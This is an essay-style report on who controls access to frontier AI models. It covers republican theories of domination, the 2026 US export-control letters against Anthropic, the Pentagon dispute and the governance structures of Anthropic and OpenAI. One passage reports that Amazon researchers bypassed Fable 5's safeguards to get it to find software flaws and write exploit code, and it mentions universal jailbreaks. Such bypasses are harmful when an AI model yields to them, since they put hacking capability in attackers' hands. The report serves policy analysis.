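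Carter's position is the stronger one if a gatekeeper is certain never to want to cut anyone off without cause, since it is hard to say what an appeal panel would then add. But nobody can be certain of that about a real company. Outsiders struggle to verify motives, and the people who hold them can leave. Outsiders can, however, read an appeal panel's rules and count how often it overrules the company. Even someone who agrees with Carter therefore has good reason to focus on limiting the gatekeeper's power rather than improving its character. Lovett similarly describes the republican aim as making the master less of a master rather than a better person.

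Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, observes that the two definitions of freedom might lead to the same judgements either because they describe the same thing or because they describe different things that usually occur together. Which explanation is right makes little practical difference for most gatekeepers, because a company that nobody can check is also more likely to abuse its position. It matters only for a gatekeeper whose sincerity is beyond doubt.

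### Whether anyone can escape unchecked power

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that nobody can have freedom as Pettit defines it. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. None is strong enough to coerce the slave alone, but any two could do it together. The slave is safe only because all three are kind. Pettit does not count kindness as a check, so he would have to say that the masters dominate the slave.

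Simpson thinks we are all in this position. He describes a young Dalit, a member of a group the Indian caste system treated as untouchable, drawing water from a village well. His neighbours now reject caste and would never attack him, but only their convictions stop them from joining together to do it. A state could protect him, but then he would need protection from the state, and citizens strong enough to restrain the state could also turn on him. The same problem would arise if Anthropic gave its list of approved users to an independent board, because its members could collude, as could any judges who supervised them.

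Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might conceivably join forces have the power to do so only if they also know of each other's willingness and share a plan. A woman who jogs through a park each evening passes the homes of many people, any two of whom could overpower her. Even if two of them wanted to attack her, neither would know about the other, and asking would be risky. She therefore does not need to win the favour of every pair of neighbours. By contrast, when a Black customer sat in a café in the segregated American South, every white customer knew that the others would help to throw him out, so they dominated him even if they let him finish his coffee.

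This answer works well for strangers in a park but less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit admit that a slave's three masters might easily come to an understanding, which would give him reason to fear them. They describe this as a probability that the masters will come to dominate him, which is close to what Carter would say. Sharing control over an access list therefore reduces the danger, but not by much if the people who share it meet every week and want the same things.

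Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on the virtue of one's fellow citizens. This gives some support to judging a gatekeeper by its motives, since every system of checks eventually relies on somebody's good faith. But it does not show that everyone should rely on one company's good faith when checks are available.

### Protection from attackers

Supporters of restrictions can also use the argument from domination. If anyone could use Mythos Preview, a criminal gang might be able to shut down a weakly defended hospital whenever it liked, and the hospital would then depend on the gang's goodwill. Lovett and Pettit say that an armed mugger who finds you alone in a park dominates you whether or not he robs you. The gang would have the same kind of power over the hospital. Many gangs could have this power at once, and none would have to publish rules for using it. A restriction could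 therefore reduce domination overall, even though it gives one company a new power.

Republican political theorists have considered this problem before, because a state that can protect citizens from each other can also dominate them. Pettit still wants a state, but one that protects its citizens without dominating them, which means that somebody has to check its power. The danger from attackers can likewise justify having a gatekeeper, but not an unchecked one. A company with a known address is also much easier to check than a criminal gang.

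Lovett discusses a similar objection, that parents have a great deal of unchecked power over their children, yet few people want to abolish the family. But we should ask whether family life would be worse if parents had less of this power and everything else stayed the same. The law reduced parents' power by giving children rights, and families survived. We can ask the same question about each of a gatekeeper's powers. A gatekeeper probably cannot stop checking the identity of people who want attack tools without losing the protection, but it could probably give up the right to remove a long-standing user without explanation when there is no emergency.

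### The argument in debates about AI

Critics have mostly objected that access restrictions concentrate power that will later be abused. Howard (2023) made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responding to proposals to license the development of frontier models. He reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a pen or a computer. The only way to prevent misuse would be to keep the full model from the public and offer a narrow service instead, which would give the staff of a few companies far more power than everyone else. Howard argued that people who crave power would then try to get jobs in those companies, or in the government departments that supervise them, and that organisations that began with good intentions would end up controlled by people expert at chasing profits.

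Howard's argument applies even if everyone is sincere at the start, because he expects the power itself to attract the wrong people and motives to get worse. This is mostly a prediction, though, and some of his other assumptions have held up poorly. He thought any large company or government could escape the restrictions by training its own model for around $100 million. Three years later, Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Fewer organisations can therefore escape a gatekeeper than Howard expected, which makes his worry about concentration more serious. He proposed supporting openly available models because most people would use them to create and protect, but that helps little if a few attackers can do great damage before the defenders catch up.

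The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy think tank, makes the argument without relying on doubts about Anthropic. In a June 2026 analysis, it rejects the idea that the company acted maliciously, praises its public commitment to ethics and accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. But it warns of precedents that "less-friendly actors in Silicon Valley could exploit down the road".

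These actors could use Anthropic's restriction as a precedent without gaining control of the company. Another developer that wanted to keep a profitable capability for favoured customers could point to Project Glasswing and say that it was only following responsible practice. Limits on who may buy or run Anthropic would not prevent this. It would help more if Anthropic published the evidence of danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, because a developer without such evidence would find the precedent harder to use. The Stimson Center favours spending on faster repairs and stronger defences, so that there is less reason to restrict access.

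Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, comes closest to the argument from domination. He takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and describes many leaders of frontier developers as thoughtful people, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". In his view, the problem with the safeguard that Anthropic at first hid from users was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that the company decided badly. Anthropic's change of course did not settle that complaint, because the company made that decision too.

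The difficulty is that somebody has to decide who gets access. Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale computing power and advanced models. If the commons built a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, its managers would have to choose whom to admit, and the people they refused could make the same complaint about the managers. Lovett points out that one can reduce domination either by limiting the master's power or by making people less dependent on him. A commons would at least make researchers less dependent, by giving them another place to seek access.

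In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the computer scientist Ng (2026) trusts Anthropic's stated reasons less than the others do. He accepts its limits on hacking and biological weapons, but thinks its safety case for limiting AI research "rang hollow". He compares that limit to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. His objection is partly about motive, and it concerns a power Anthropic had already used.

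His wider point does concern unused power. Anthropic changed its rules suddenly, and within days the US government used export controls to cut off foreign users. Ng reports that businesses and governments responded by looking for AI that nobody could take away. They now have to pay for alternatives even if no gatekeeper ever cuts them off again. This would surprise neither Pettit nor Carter, since the businesses have good reason to fear a powerful supplier, and the events of June gave them grounds to think interference more likely than they had supposed. Even a sincere gatekeeper that never abuses its position can therefore impose costs on others, because they cannot be sure it never will.

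### What a sincere gatekeeper would have to do

Under the argument from domination, even a gatekeeper that everyone knows is sincere should give up its unaccountable power over access. It may still refuse dangerous applicants, but it should tell them why, apply criteria they can read, and let them appeal to someone it cannot overrule or dismiss. A policy that the gatekeeper can rewrite is not enough, because users would still depend on its willingness to keep the policy. In an emergency, it could suspend a user first and explain afterwards. These duties would begin once people depended on the model, even if the restriction would last only a few months.

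The argument from later abuse is weaker against a short restriction. If the gatekeeper's power will end before control of the company can change, knowing that the gatekeeper is sincere may be enough reassurance. For a longer restriction, the gatekeeper has to plan for a successor it would not trust. It could set an expiry date that only an outside body can extend, avoid collecting records it does not need, and make it hard to use the list of approved users for another purpose. An appeal panel would address this concern only if the next owner could not abolish it.

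While it behaves well, a sincere gatekeeper loses only some speed and takes on some administrative work by accepting such limits. It can reasonably refuse a limit that would let attackers gain access, such as a requirement to disclose exactly how its classifiers recognise dangerous requests. It would find it harder to justify keeping a power it never intended to use.

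## How the US government gained a say over company access lists in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By October it admitted organisations to its strictest tier of access only after a joint review with the US government, although Congress had passed no law giving the government this role. Letters, a published order and testimony to Congress document much of what happened in between. The rest comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

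### The first objection and the executive order

Only press reports describe the earliest intervention. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies to the 50 or so organisations in Project Glasswing. Officials reportedly saw the model's hacking skill as a security concern. They also reportedly worried that new users might limit the government's own access, because Anthropic seemed to have less computing power than its competitors.

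The worry about computing power has little to do with safety. If the report is right, officials wanted to keep companies out partly so that agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which already had the model, would not have to compete with them for computing power. The Decoder mentions no legal instrument, so Anthropic could presumably have gone ahead. It did not announce a larger programme until 2 June, so it either waited or changed officials' minds.

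On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The agencies would use a classified process to set a threshold for hacking ability, and a model that passed it would be a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether a new model qualified, and the NSA's director would decide. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

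The order's stated aim was to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Nobody would lose access they already had, but a company that officials and the developer passed over would have to wait for a later release. It could not sue the government under the order, which creates no enforceable rights. But the order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate, so a government may help organisations that a developer's list leaves out.

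The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft because he worried about stifling AI innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found only one substantive difference between the two texts: the draft would have given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30. The firm still wondered whether officials would use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

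### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, or Claude Mythos 5, the version for approved partners. This covered people abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, estimates that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for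 everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied his rule to citizens of every country, including allies, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

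It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software did not. The department might reply that foreign developers can train a copy of a model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, yet the export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later.

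The government's security case was stronger than its legal case. Only Anthropic's safeguards kept users of Fable 5 from accessing hacking skills that the company ranks above those of nearly all human experts. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had already warned that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. An official who learned of a partial bypass within three days of the launch could not know how much further attackers might take it. Mayer Brown criticises the order's reach but accepts that the public record supported the department's fear of foreign military intelligence.

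Anthropic disputed how much the bypass revealed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to compare with them.

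Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter, but argued that the rules did not require them to.

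On this evidence, officials could reasonably have asked for a short suspension while experts tested the bypass. It is harder to defend a rule that treated a British hospital the same as a Russian spy agency, or that came without findings Anthropic could answer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a transparent and fair process based in statute.

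### From a ban to a list of approved partners

On 26 June, Lutnick relaxed the order for named organisations. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the entities listed in an attached Annex A. It also exempted the foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic. He said he did so because appropriate safeguards were now in place for these partners. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

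Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Many members of Project Glasswing, including the foreign ones, therefore had to keep waiting. Lutnick's annex also had legal force, which Anthropic's list never had. The company could face prosecution if it served an organisation missing from the annex and a foreign employee there used the model.

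The same day, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the administration had asked it to, though without an order. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, that only customers approved by the administration would get the model. OpenAI put it more mildly in its announcement, describing a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A company can share a list without submitting it for approval, but OpenAI had good reason not to insist on the difference, because its main rival had just lost two products overnight. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

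On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both of Anthropic's models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which it said blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless requests. The company promised government agencies earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for official tests.

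Anthropic also wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to the remaining partners in Project Glasswing, both American and foreign. By then it no longer needed a licence to serve any of them. According to Anthropic's own account, the government still influenced the list after the order that gave it that influence had ended.

### Approval that is officially voluntary

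In mid-July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to decide which companies and other organizations could use the newest AI models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). CNBC cited two unnamed sources. A White House official, also unnamed, denied that the government approves AI releases and called participation voluntary.

The report also covered Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched that week. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a claim by CNBC's source that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of which companies get new models. The executive order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and gave it no role in choosing who may use a model. If the source is right, officials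 were already repurposing Gold Eagle the week it launched.

The public evidence supports a position between the two accounts. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer may decline to take part, but it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. The joint review for Anthropic's strictest tier shows that officials have a say over some applicants, but it does not show that they approve every name on every list.

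The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The publicly known details come from unnamed people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Even the developer's own employees would have limited access during the 30-day review. The framework does not apply to open models once developers have released them. It was unclear how the trusted partners would be chosen or whether they could include foreign governments.

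These terms also limit what the government can achieve with a list. A company that cannot get Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 can look to a developer outside the arrangement. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July, and The Next Web reports that it matched or beat both American models on at least one independent benchmark.

By September, only some companies knew the rules for choosing trusted partners, and that knowledge was valuable. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership in the trusted-partner programme may be among the most sought-after in corporate America. The White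 House had still not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared that month. A company outside the process could not tell whether it had failed a test or had never been considered. Anthropic, by contrast, had at least named its first partners, and it later described its tiers.

In the autumn the administration turned to how developers monitor their models. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page voluntary accord on safety controls and audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump also created an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, to study the risks and opportunities of AI. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates to carry out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with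 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place a month later, but none of these commitments defines who counts as a trusted partner.

Outsiders may find it harder to check the government's security claims. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) reports that CAISI, by then renamed, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In July, Kessler had cited the centre as evidence that the government assesses models independently.

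### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon restricted the use of Anthropic's models without needing an access list. It wanted its AI contracts to permit any lawful use, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defence contractors could no longer use the models in their government work. Yet the NSA, which is part of the same department, had access to Mythos Preview in April.

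The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company's challenges produced opposite rulings. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic. She found one designation invalid under its statute and an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports that contractors must therefore still comply with that designation. Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling by mid-November.

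The Washington majority, much like a supporter of structural evaluation, did not require Anthropic to have hostile intent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Anthropic "was willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might fail to engage when needed. The Pentagon's complaint resembles that of a security firm that depends on Anthropic for access.

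Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors less certain.

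The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive, even though each had evidence from both sides. Judge Lin found retaliation, while the Washington majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials there considered essential, not for its views on AI policy. For Judge Lin, the bad motive helped make the restriction unlawful because the Constitution forbids officials to punish speech. Even with a good motive, the restriction might still have been unlawful.

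The finding of retaliation does not settle why Lutnick acted in June. He ran a different department, used a different law and had Amazon's report to consider. But some observers saw his directive as further punishment. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former administration official, who could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

### Whether company lists drew the government in

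Critics of access restrictions might give a simple account of these events, in which Anthropic built a list for safety and officials took it over. The April objection supports this account, since officials could hardly have blocked 70 additional companies if Anthropic had not been admitting companies by name. The executive order adopted the same arrangement by providing for trusted partners with early access, and Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the clearinghouse resembled Project Glasswing. The strongest evidence is that when Lutnick wanted to relax his ban without ending it, he restored the model that had a vetted group of users. He could not do the same for Fable 5 because it had no comparable list to shorten.

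But the most forceful intervention, Lutnick's first letter, excluded people by nationality rather than by a list, and it covered a model that anyone could buy. The Pentagon's designation did not depend on a list either. In OpenAI's case, the government made its request first and OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.6 to a list of partners, which is the reverse of the order critics describe.

The lists and the interventions also had a common cause. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was good at hacking, and that skill would have worried officials whatever Anthropic had done. If the company had put the model on general sale in April, the government might well have used export controls sooner.

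The government, however, already had only some of the powers it needed. Congress had passed the export statute in 2018, but Mayer Brown points out that a bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which the bill's sponsors evidently thought it lacked. An official can still send a letter on doubtful legal grounds, and a company with 90 minutes to comply cannot wait for a judge to rule.

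Another explanation blames Anthropic's warnings. O'Brien reports that David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and announced a "cyber weapon". The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. The warnings probably made the directive easier to justify. But the UK AI Security Institute had found much the same skills in its own tests, and a developer that hid a danger to avoid regulation would not deserve credit for it.

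Central control by the developer seems to have mattered more than any list. Lutnick could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide because it ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud providers controlled. He could not have done this to an open-weight model. The company lists therefore did not cause the government to intervene, but they let it choose who got access back, which made it easier for officials to favour some users over others.

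This makes Anthropic's motive less reassuring than it seemed in April. Anthropic may have built the list for entirely sincere reasons, but within weeks officials were reportedly weighing requests to join it against the government's own need for computing power.

### Why Anthropic cut off every customer

American users lost access too, although Lutnick's directive did not mention them. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Neither an internet address nor a credit card shows a user's citizenship. An internet address may reveal roughly where someone is, but the directive treated even a French engineer in Boston as a foreign national.

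Business customers posed a harder problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that companies build models into their own tools, which may send requests automatically on behalf of employees and contractors. If a bank did this through a single account, Anthropic could know that the bank was American without knowing who had typed the question.

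Anthropic had vetted every member of Project Glasswing, but that did not solve this problem because the members were organisations and the directive applied to individuals. An approved American bank could still have had an Indian programmer on its security team. The second letter exempted the approved partners' foreign employees, so Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 without checking anyone's nationality.

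If Anthropic had already verified every user's nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, and the order would have done less harm at first. But an order that spares Americans may last longer, because the people with the most influence over the US government have less reason to complain about it.

Whether nationality checks reduce the total harm depends on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose 40 of every 100 users are American. Without checks, all 100 lose access, and an 18-day restriction causes 1,800 days of lost use. With checks, only the 60 foreigners lose access, and their losses reach the same total after 30 days. The numbers are invented, but on these assumptions the checks reduce the total harm only if the restriction ends within 30 days. The checks also place all of the harm on people who cannot vote in American elections.

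Nationality checks would also make selective exclusion easier. If an official asked a developer to remove one country's citizens during a trade dispute, a developer that had recorded its users' nationalities could no longer say this was technically impossible. Companies may already be collecting such records. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and whether those users can reach the restricted models. The identity documents that Anthropic collects from individual security researchers may also show nationality.

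Nationality checks would have had a modest security benefit. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or set up an American company, and a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards works the same whoever uses it. The checks would have stopped casual foreign users much more reliably than the military intelligence services that Lutnick's legal grounds were about.

A narrower order could have spared most users without any new records. Lutnick could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique first, or limited the rule to the countries in the regulation he cited. He could also have given Anthropic a few days to have its American business customers confirm in writing that only people the order allowed would use the models. Waiting would have carried some risk if attackers already knew the technique, so a complete shutdown for a day or two might still have made sense. Anthropic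 could then have restored each customer's access when its written confirmation arrived.

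## How control can pass to new owners, changed leaders or insiders

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters that changed who could use Anthropic's models. Control over access can also change without a government order. Somebody can buy the company, its leaders can change their minds, or an employee can use or alter a model without permission.

Whoever ran Anthropic next would take over its models, its list of approved organisations, the settings of its safety classifiers, identity documents from security researchers and records of what customers have asked. The new management could also use the existing clause that lets Anthropic withdraw access "in our sole discretion", without needing any new agreement from the organisations on the list.

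### What it would take to buy Anthropic

Anthropic's ownership changed in 2026. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It listed on the Nasdaq in November and raised more than $80 billion, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*.

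ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that new pressure to deliver profits will test Anthropic's commitment to benefiting humanity. This pressure could distort an access restriction. Investors might want Anthropic to admit paying customers before vetting them properly, or to limit the number of customers and charge each one more.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This duty lets the directors turn down profitable business for the sake of safety. It gives little protection to a hospital that Anthropic denies access, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

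The main obstacle to a buyer is the way Anthropic divides votes among five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
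| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company to its public purpose. The trust has five seats, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January.

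A rival developer that bought every Class A share on the market would still have less than half of the general votes, and those votes elect only a minority of the directors. The rival could not buy the trust's share either, because the trustees may not sell it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors this structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult. A sale the company wanted would still be possible. Mergers in Delaware generally need approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the buyer would have to win over the founders and at least some of the directors chosen by the trust.

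Investors and suppliers can also put pressure on a company without holding votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. If its revenue fell short, a cloud provider could offer easier terms in return for early access to the next restricted model, and so gain that access without buying the company.

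### Who can overrule the trust

The trust has less control over the board than the table suggests. According to Head Topics, the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, will sit on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board.

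Suppose the trustees discover that the chief executive is selling exclusive access to a dangerous model. They cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they have to act through the board. The three directors they elect would need the seventh director's vote to remove him. If that director sided with the chief executive, the trustees could not replace the director unless the founders' committee agreed.

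On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees could protect the trust by refusing, and many joined Anthropic because they care about safety. But staff who own shares would lose money, as the founders would, if the trust blocked a profitable product. NDTV's columnist estimates that each founder is worth about $20 billion and doubts that seven people with such similar beliefs will check one another. Each remaining founder has one vote in Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders can direct 50.1% of the company's general votes.

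Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, although he thinks it still looks set up for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The Standard reports that once most founders have left and their special share has ended, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile investor to replace them quickly. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone not committed to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions, but the new holder would choose most of the people who interpret them.

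The founders' extra votes are new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports, citing two unnamed people, that the votes were meant to insulate the company's leaders from shareholder pressure. They will probably do so, and someone who trusts the founders has good reason to welcome that, because the motive behind Project Glasswing should now survive the stock-market listing. But the votes do not check the founders themselves, and none of the five share classes gives a say to the organisations that depend on Anthropic for access or to those it has turned away.

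### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI relies on a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to control its business. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares. Someone who bought the rest would therefore not control the board.

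The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Its members include the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The introduction to his lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), describes the committee as governing safety and security practices across OpenAI. Christiano, speaking only for himself, argues in the lectures that developers should probably slow down now. The foundation has therefore given a seat to at least one person who will publicly recommend a step that could cost OpenAI a lot of money.

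The foundation's directors choose their own successors, so no shareholder can vote them out. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the foundation as a charity. They also negotiated conditions for the reorganisation and could ask a court to enforce them. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the reorganisation took effect, which is a weakness because people in both positions have to supervise decisions they helped to make.

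OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board had similar authority but could not make its decision hold when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, without anyone needing to amend the nonprofit's rules, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if they ever opposed the founders, because a developer is worth little without its researchers.

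### A government as shareholder

Governments already own small stakes in frontier developers. For example, the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic in 2025. A fund with a few percent of the shares has no power over who may use a model, but a company that wants more money from the fund may listen to it.

Two American deals in other industries suggest how a government could gain more control over an AI developer. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two months earlier it had allowed a Japanese company to buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government receive a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A hypothetical golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto new foreign customers without having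 to outvote anyone. Anthropic's trust could not prevent this if the directors accepted the terms in exchange for a contract or a licence.

A government with such a share would help set the rules for access, use the models itself and profit from their sale. It might refuse an applicant for security reasons, to save computing power for its own agencies or to keep prices high, and the applicant could hardly tell which. But public ownership could make a gatekeeper more accountable if a legislature supervised the shareholding and published the reasons for each veto.

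Dario Amodei has said he would accept some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he thinks would take years to arrange. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him telling CBS that a single government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". The article gives him little credit for this, because nobody voted on whether companies should build such systems.

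### When the same leaders change a commitment

A company's promises can change even if its owners and leaders stay the same. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new version dropped this pledge and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

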